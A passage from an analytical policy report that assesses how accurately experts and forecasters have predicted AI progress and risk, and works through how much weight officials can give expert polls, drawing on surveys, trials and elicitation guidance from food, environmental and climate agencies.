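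The 2023 survey is the hardest to defend, because researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050, and AI reached it within three years. But that forecast is compatible with some chance of reaching it by 2026. To score the survey fairly, an analyst would need to know how high that chance was in the combined forecast.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected one-year forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most respondents came through X and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a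 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
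| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath result makes the respondents look better at forecasting than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's score of 24% was already above the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. About two-thirds of the people on the final leaderboard answered after it, when o3's score gave them a much better starting point.

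Some errors came from figures the organisers supplied. They gave 35% as the best Cybench score because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. Their revenue figure for OpenAI dated from August, and Epoch AI puts the companies' correct combined revenue for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected combined revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old data explain only a small part of the error.

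Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. This undercuts a remark in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how far high scores are from human-level AI, and the results don't favour either group.

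#### Missed thresholds of dangerous ability

AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be before safeguards are applied. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in the ability to act autonomously, and both happened. The median forecast for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, but Epoch AI counts that as having happened too.

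The last result is less reliable than the others. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the question would be impossible to settle, but the final scoring counted it as a "yes". An official who relies on a track record should check whether the organisers changed how they resolved a question after forecasts were submitted.

A separate study supports the view that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They thought recent AI capabilities could multiply that risk by two to five. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025, before the institute had published the results.

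The experts were wrong about when AI would be able to do this, but they may still be right about how much the risk would rise if it could. An official could keep that conditional estimate and treat the condition as met. Doing the same with an ordinary risk forecast would be a mistake, because it combines the date and the consequences. The conditional estimate has no track record, though, and success on a test doesn't prove that a model would help a real attacker.

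### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Experts have also expected too much from AI. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

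This was a narrow test with early-2025 tools, and it doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. In early 2026, METR reported signs of a speed-up. But by then many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, so those who accepted the trial's conditions were no longer typical, and METR considered the new estimate unreliable. The experts' forecast may have been wrong mainly about timing.

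Forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament erred in both directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled all the questions, leaving no sign of bias. When forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high, and the true value was often below the range that forecasters had considered likely.

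People with the most dramatic expectations have also made forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but that the company's valuation grew more slowly than predicted. The scenario also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as AI Digest's respondents did.

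### Telling a bias from noise

Ten of the forecasts above concern AI's performance on a test by a fixed date and have resolved: four from the 2022 tournament, five from AI Digest and one from LEAP, on LiveCodeBench Pro. Using the experts' figures for the tournament, AI did better than the median forecast in nine cases and worse in one, SWE-bench Verified. If forecasters' errors were independent and unbiased, AI would beat the median forecast about half the time, and would do so in nine or more of ten cases about 1% of the time.

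That overstates the evidence in two ways. AI Digest's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly perfect, and without them, seven of the eight remaining forecasts were too low, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. The results are also not independent, because one good model can raise several scores at once. But Prieto found that different forecasters erred in the same direction on an earlier set of questions, so the most likely explanation is that forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark progress.

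Outside benchmarks, the forecasts have not erred in a consistent direction. Forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, computing power and programmers' productivity. There are few such questions, and they cover very different things. An official could reasonably assume that AI will pass a technical test sooner than a panel expects, but should not apply the same correction to a forecast of job losses or fraud.

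The size of a correction is harder to judge than its direction. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament covered almost three years and missed by a wide margin, while AI Digest's covered one year and came much closer. The shorter horizon may explain the improvement, or forecasters may have learned to expect rapid progress. AI Digest's respondents also expected unusually fast AI progress, so a more typical panel might have done worse. An official would do better to plot the recent trend next to the panel's forecast than to add a fixed amount to every estimate.

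A count of hits and misses doesn't show whether forecasts are biased or just subject to random error. The State of AI Report, an annual review, classes 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Readers can't use these counts to correct the next prediction without knowing whether the misses were too bold or too timid.

### From benchmarks to risks and priorities

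None of these resolved questions were about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so the record shows how well experts predicted dangerous abilities, but not how well they predicted how often people would use those abilities to do harm. Better models may help criminals find flaws in software, but they can also help defenders fix those flaws. An expert who underestimated AI's scores on hacking tests may therefore have either underestimated or overestimated the danger.

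Superforecasters in the tournament gave lower probabilities of extinction than the experts did, and they also predicted AI benchmark results less accurately. The experts may therefore be right about extinction too. But if underestimating AI progress led people to underestimate the risk of extinction, participants with the best short-run scores might be expected to give higher probabilities of extinction, and FRI found no such pattern. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so comparing scores on those questions alone would be a fairer test.

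The MIT panel's five-year estimates run until about 2030, but even then their outcomes will be little help in judging the panel's accuracy. If a catastrophe with a forecast probability of 20% doesn't happen, that is almost no evidence against the forecast, and the panel's risks are probably too closely linked to count as independent tests.

Some of the beliefs behind a ranking of priorities can be checked against events, even though the ranking itself cannot. Suppose an expert in 2023 ranked AI-assisted hacking low because models capable of it seemed twenty years away. If such models arrive in 2026, the ranking is out of date, even if the expert's values and reasoning were sound. An official using an old poll can check its written comments for such assumptions and ask respondents whether they would still give the same answer. Organisers can make this easier by asking respondents which ability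 they expect AI to gain, by when, and whether an earlier date would change their ranking.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will provide more evidence on long-range judgement. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast badly. Three years of results were probably not enough to settle this.

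## Deciding how much weight a poll gets

An official usually has to act long before events show whether a panel was right. The earlier checks still help the official estimate roughly how far a vote should change their mind, and then judge whether a change of that size would affect the decision.

### What 43 votes out of 59 are worth

In the 2026 Summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover. Suppose a funder is considering moving money to that problem from others, and initially thinks the move is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose also that each respondent has a 65% chance of being right, whichever answer is true.

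A vote in favour is then 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or 1.86, times as likely if the move is right as if it is wrong. Each vote against cancels one vote in favour, leaving a margin of 27 votes (43 − 16). If the respondents' errors were independent, the odds that the move is right would be 1.86²⁷ to 1, or about 18 million to 1.

No poll should make anyone that sure. If the correlation between errors is 0.3, the 59 respondents carry as much information as about 3.2 independent experts. Shrinking the 27-vote margin in the same proportion gives 27 × 3.2 ÷ 59, or about 1.47 votes. The odds fall to 1.86^1.47, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71%.

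The table shows how this probability changes with the respondents' skill and the correlation between their errors.

| Chance that each respondent is right | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99.6% | 69% | 57% | 55% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 83% | 64% | 59% |
| 65% | over 99.9% | 92% | 71% | 64% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 99% | 83% | 73% |

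With a correlation of 0.5, the whole vote is worth slightly less than one respondent's opinion. Both the skill and the correlation are assumptions, so the 71% illustrates the method and is not a finding about takeover risk.

The funder's initial estimate matters as much as the vote. A funder who first gave the move a 20% chance of being right would end at 38%, and one who began at 80% would end at 91%.

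The calculation also simplifies a great deal. It assumes the question has a yes-or-no answer, although the right answer depends on the funder's values and on how much money would move. It also assumes every respondent is equally skilled, and it counts all 16 other respondents as opponents, although some may have wanted no change. Shrinking the margin in proportion is a rule of thumb. A more formal model, in which nearly all panelists are right on some questions and most are wrong on others, gives 66% with the same skill and correlation.

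The assumption most likely to fail is that respondents are equally good at recognising a right move and a wrong one. People at a meeting on existential risk may lean towards spending more on such risks whatever the evidence. Suppose 80% of them would favour the move if it were right, and 50% would favour it if it were wrong. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but the same vote implies only a 57% probability that the move is right.

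### Whether the answer would change the decision

An official can often stop worrying about a poll's accuracy after checking which option is best under each panellist's answer. In the earlier example, five experts estimated the chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down a national power grid. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on either grid security or fraud prevention. Fraud prevention would save $600 million, and an attack on the grid would cost $10 billion.

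| Chance of an attack | Benefit if grid security halves the risk | Benefit if it removes a twentieth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 5% (the median) | $250 million | $25 million |
| 20% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 60% | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 17.2% (the mean) | $860 million | $86 million |

If grid security halves the risk, it beats fraud prevention whenever the chance of an attack is above 12%. Two of the experts put the chance above 12% and three put it below. Grid security ranks higher if the official uses the mean estimate, and fraud prevention ranks higher if the official uses the median. An official who saw only one of them would not know how easily the ranking could change.

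If grid security removes only a twentieth of the risk, fraud prevention is the better choice even if the most worried expert is right. The experts still disagree by a factor of 600, but resolving their disagreement wouldn't change the choice, which depends on how well grid security works.

### Buying better information first

When the ranking flips, the official can calculate how much learning more before choosing would be worth. Suppose grid security halves the risk and each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. Choosing grid security now has an average benefit of $860 million. An official who could find out which expert was right would choose fraud prevention in three cases and grid security in two, for an average benefit of (3 × $600 million + $1 billion + $3 billion) ÷ 5 = $1.16 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $300 million, before accounting for its cost and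 the delay.

Real studies are less reliable, but this one would only need to establish whether the chance of an attack is above or below 12%. If it had an 80% chance of getting that right, it would be worth about $127 million. If it had only a 60% chance, it would be worth nothing, because the official would choose grid security whatever the study found. Even after a reassuring result, grid security would still have an average benefit of about $690 million.

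A second panel is one way to learn more, but its members need different sources of error from the first panel's. Suppose the Summit's organisers had polled another 59 people of the same kind, and they had split the same way. If errors had a correlation of 0.3 across all 118 people, the funder's 71% would rise to just under 72%. If the second group's errors were unrelated to the first group's, the figure would rise to 86%.

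An experiment can correct a belief that everyone on a panel shares. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helped novices with three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some of the 153 participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use several AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median forecast that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

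The trial's result would have mattered a great deal to a ministry deciding whether to restrict what those models could tell novices about laboratory work, but much less to one planning general preparedness. Before the trial, the median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards it was 0.2%. A $100 million vaccine programme that would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss would still have been worth funding, because its expected benefit would have fallen from $300 million to $200 million. The trial also tested only models from mid-2025, so it provides little reassurance about the much stronger ones that followed.

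### Four uses that need different evidence

How much weight a poll can bear depends on what the official wants from it.

A poll needs the least accuracy when the aim is to find neglected issues. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a July 2025 workshop, calls the automation of AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, although the experts disagreed about how likely it was. That is enough reason to assign a few analysts to the subject. Averages are a poor way to find neglected issues, because an issue that only two of 59 people mention will rank near the bottom, even if those two have noticed something the others missed. The written comments are often more useful. If no panellist mentions a risk, that is weak evidence that it is unimportant, especially if they all work in the same field.

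A panel can supply a probability only if it answers a well-defined question on a scale fine enough for the decision. A survey at Anthropic failed this test. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen answers of "unlikely" would be consistent with a chance of 1% or 49%.

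Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but METR found that one of them never directly answered the question. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input on whether to rule out a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting employees give any percentage. In this case a weak poll supported a claim of safety, whereas critics of expert polls usually worry that they exaggerate danger.

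Few AI polls ask what each option would cost and achieve, so they are a weak basis for ranking options. An official can still use a poll to draw up a shortlist by dropping options that do badly in every question format and among every group of experts. The official can then rank the remaining options by cost and effectiveness.

An expert poll adds almost nothing to a policy's political legitimacy. The 43 people at the Summit represented only themselves, and a thousand AI researchers would have no greater right to decide how a country spends its taxes. A minister can fairly cite a poll to show that they consulted people who know the subject. But a minister who cites it as the reason citizens should accept a policy presents a choice about values as a technical finding, and makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

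### How public bodies limit their reliance on experts

Agencies that deal with food, pollution and the climate have long had to use expert judgement where data are missing. Their guidance on doing so is stricter than the standards AI policymakers usually apply to polls.

The European Food Safety Authority advises the European Union on food risks. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) tells staff to start with a model of how a hazard leads to harm, roughly estimate every uncertain number in it, and test which ones most affect the result. Only those numbers go to a full expert panel. For AI-assisted fraud, this might mean asking experts about the number of attackers and taking the average loss per victim from bank records.

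EFSA also divides the work among three groups. One defines the problem, another chooses the method and the experts, and the third questions the experts. The groups can share members, but each must document its own decisions in a technical report that lets the public review the study. The experts receive confidential feedback on their own answers.

EFSA's later *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) makes scientists responsible for analysing uncertainty and decision-makers responsible for dealing with its effect on the decision. Under the guidance, scientists should check each word of a question and replace terms such as "safe" or "negligible", which contain a judgement about acceptable risk. They should record the experts' names, reasoning and judgements, but not who said what. If they cannot rule out any probability between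 0% and 100%, they should report the question as inconclusive. AI polls rarely offer "inconclusive" as an answer, although it may be the most accurate one for some long-range risks.

The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is not official policy, considers when elicitation is worth doing. It restricts elicitation to scientific questions and excludes society's values and preferences. Like Morgan, it advises against using elicitation in place of feasible research. Elicitation may also be a waste of money if the data are too thin for experts to form a judgement. That is a problem for AI, because the risks that most need expert judgement often have the least data.

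The task force estimated that an elicitation would cost roughly $250,000 to $2 million and take eight months to two years. A review by letter cost about $25,000 and took one to four months. Even $2 million would be a small price for information worth $127 million, as in the grid example, but two years could be a long wait. The task force also wanted analysts to show decision-makers whether combining the answers differently would change which option looks best.

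EPA also had a legal reason to keep panels small. Asking more than nine people the same questions could require approval from the White House budget office, so the task force suggested nine as a convenient maximum. Adding more experts provides less information than the larger number suggests. If the correlation between experts is 0.3, nine of them are equivalent to 2.6 independent experts, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3.

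The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a vocabulary that would improve most summaries of AI polls. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks writers to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, which readers should not treat as a probability. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, writers give only the two ratings. The guidance also asks for a "traceable account" of how they reached each finding, and suggests that they write down their individual views before any discussion.

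Under this scheme, the Summit vote might count as "limited evidence, medium agreement". A unanimous vote would raise the agreement rating but not the evidence rating. A headline that "most experts" favour a policy doesn't show readers the difference between agreement and evidence.

Rules like these don't guarantee good practice. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC writers applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. The agencies also have an advantage over AI policymakers, since many of their questions concern things that someone could eventually measure, such as bacteria in meat. Their procedures transfer well to questions about cybercrime but much less well to questions about human extinction. EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* says that the case for a formal method is stronger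 the more a decision depends on a judgement, if time and resources allow, and this principle applies to both kinds of question.

### Forecasts tied to a trigger

Experts who disagree about a risk today may agree about what would change their minds. A poll's organiser can ask experts how likely a harm would be if a specific, observable event happened first, and a government can decide in advance how it would respond to that event.

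METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in a 2025 pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The main question was whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. METR reports that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

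The participants then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected AI to reach that level, or they may have thought it would make little difference.

The same participants thought they would learn little from a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, because many already expected one by 2027. An event that everyone expects makes a poor trigger. A good trigger is also informative when it doesn't occur. For example, suppose a forecaster gives acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if the trigger occurs, and thinks the trigger is 30% likely. To be consistent, that forecaster must give acceleration about a 4% chance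 if the trigger doesn't occur.

The pilot was less successful on the harms that governments care about. Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. A government could therefore use the research-project trigger as a sign of faster progress, but it would still have to decide which group to believe about the consequences.

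METR describes the results as only suggestive. With 8 experts, one or two can shift a median noticeably, and some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also not typical of the field, since only one had a doctorate in computer science and all had experience forecasting AI trends.

Later events show how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has occurred. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's measure differed from the pilot's,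 so it can't answer the pilot's question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

A company should not be the only judge of whether its own trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A law that depends on a trigger should name an outside body to decide whether the trigger event has happened and give that body access to the evidence.

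A government can also decide in advance to act on the result of an experiment. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the virus trial with newer models. The median forecast for a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, and to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. If a precaution were worthwhile only when the chance of such an outbreak was above 0.5%, a government could prepare it now, fund the repeat trial, and commit to acting if at least a quarter of the AI group succeeded.

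Conditional markets can mislead an official about a policy's effects, because a condition may be a sign of danger without causing it. This is an advantage when the official is choosing an event to trigger action, because the official only needs to know what the event is a sign of.

### Acting now or waiting for more

The funder can now use its 71% in a decision rule. Moving the money is worthwhile if the probability that the move is right, times the gain if it is, exceeds the probability that it is wrong, times the loss if it is. At 71%, the funder should go ahead unless a wrong move would do more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a right move would do good. At 57%, the figure for a panel that leaned towards spending more, the limit would be about 1.4 times.

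One argument for acting on an imperfect poll is that waiting is also a decision, and may rest on even weaker judgement. Delay can also cancel out the value of better information. In the grid example, the study with an 80% chance of being right raised the average benefit from $860 million to about $990 million. If each year of waiting cost a tenth of the benefit, a one-year study would still come out about $30 million ahead, before subtracting the cost of the study itself. A two-year study would come out about $70 million behind choosing grid security immediately. The argument is stronger for AI, because models have tended to pass technical tests sooner than forecasters expected, and a government that waits for certainty may get it only after the harm has begun.

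Those who want stronger evidence can reply that the losses from acting are often more certain than the benefits. Money for work on one risk usually comes from work on another, and a research team that loses its funding may not re-form when opinion changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about burdens also applies, since developers who lose the right to release a model deserve a better reason than the average opinion of people the poll's organisers chose. And a rule of acting on any alarming poll would reward the organisers of the most alarming ones.

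The case for acting early is convincing for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. A funder at 71% could move a fifth of the money, keep the other teams running, and set a date to review the results. A government could draft emergency powers, train inspectors or pay for incident reporting on similar evidence, because each would still have some use if the panel proved wrong.

A government should also have evidence other than opinions, such as a trial, a safety test or a record of actual incidents, before it imposes bans, licences or other measures that heavily burden people who had no say in the poll. The same standard should apply to a company that wants to release a dangerous model because its staff think the risk is low. If the harm would occur before such evidence could be gathered, the government may still have to rely on the poll, but it can limit the measure to a fixed period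 and publish in advance which findings would end it early.
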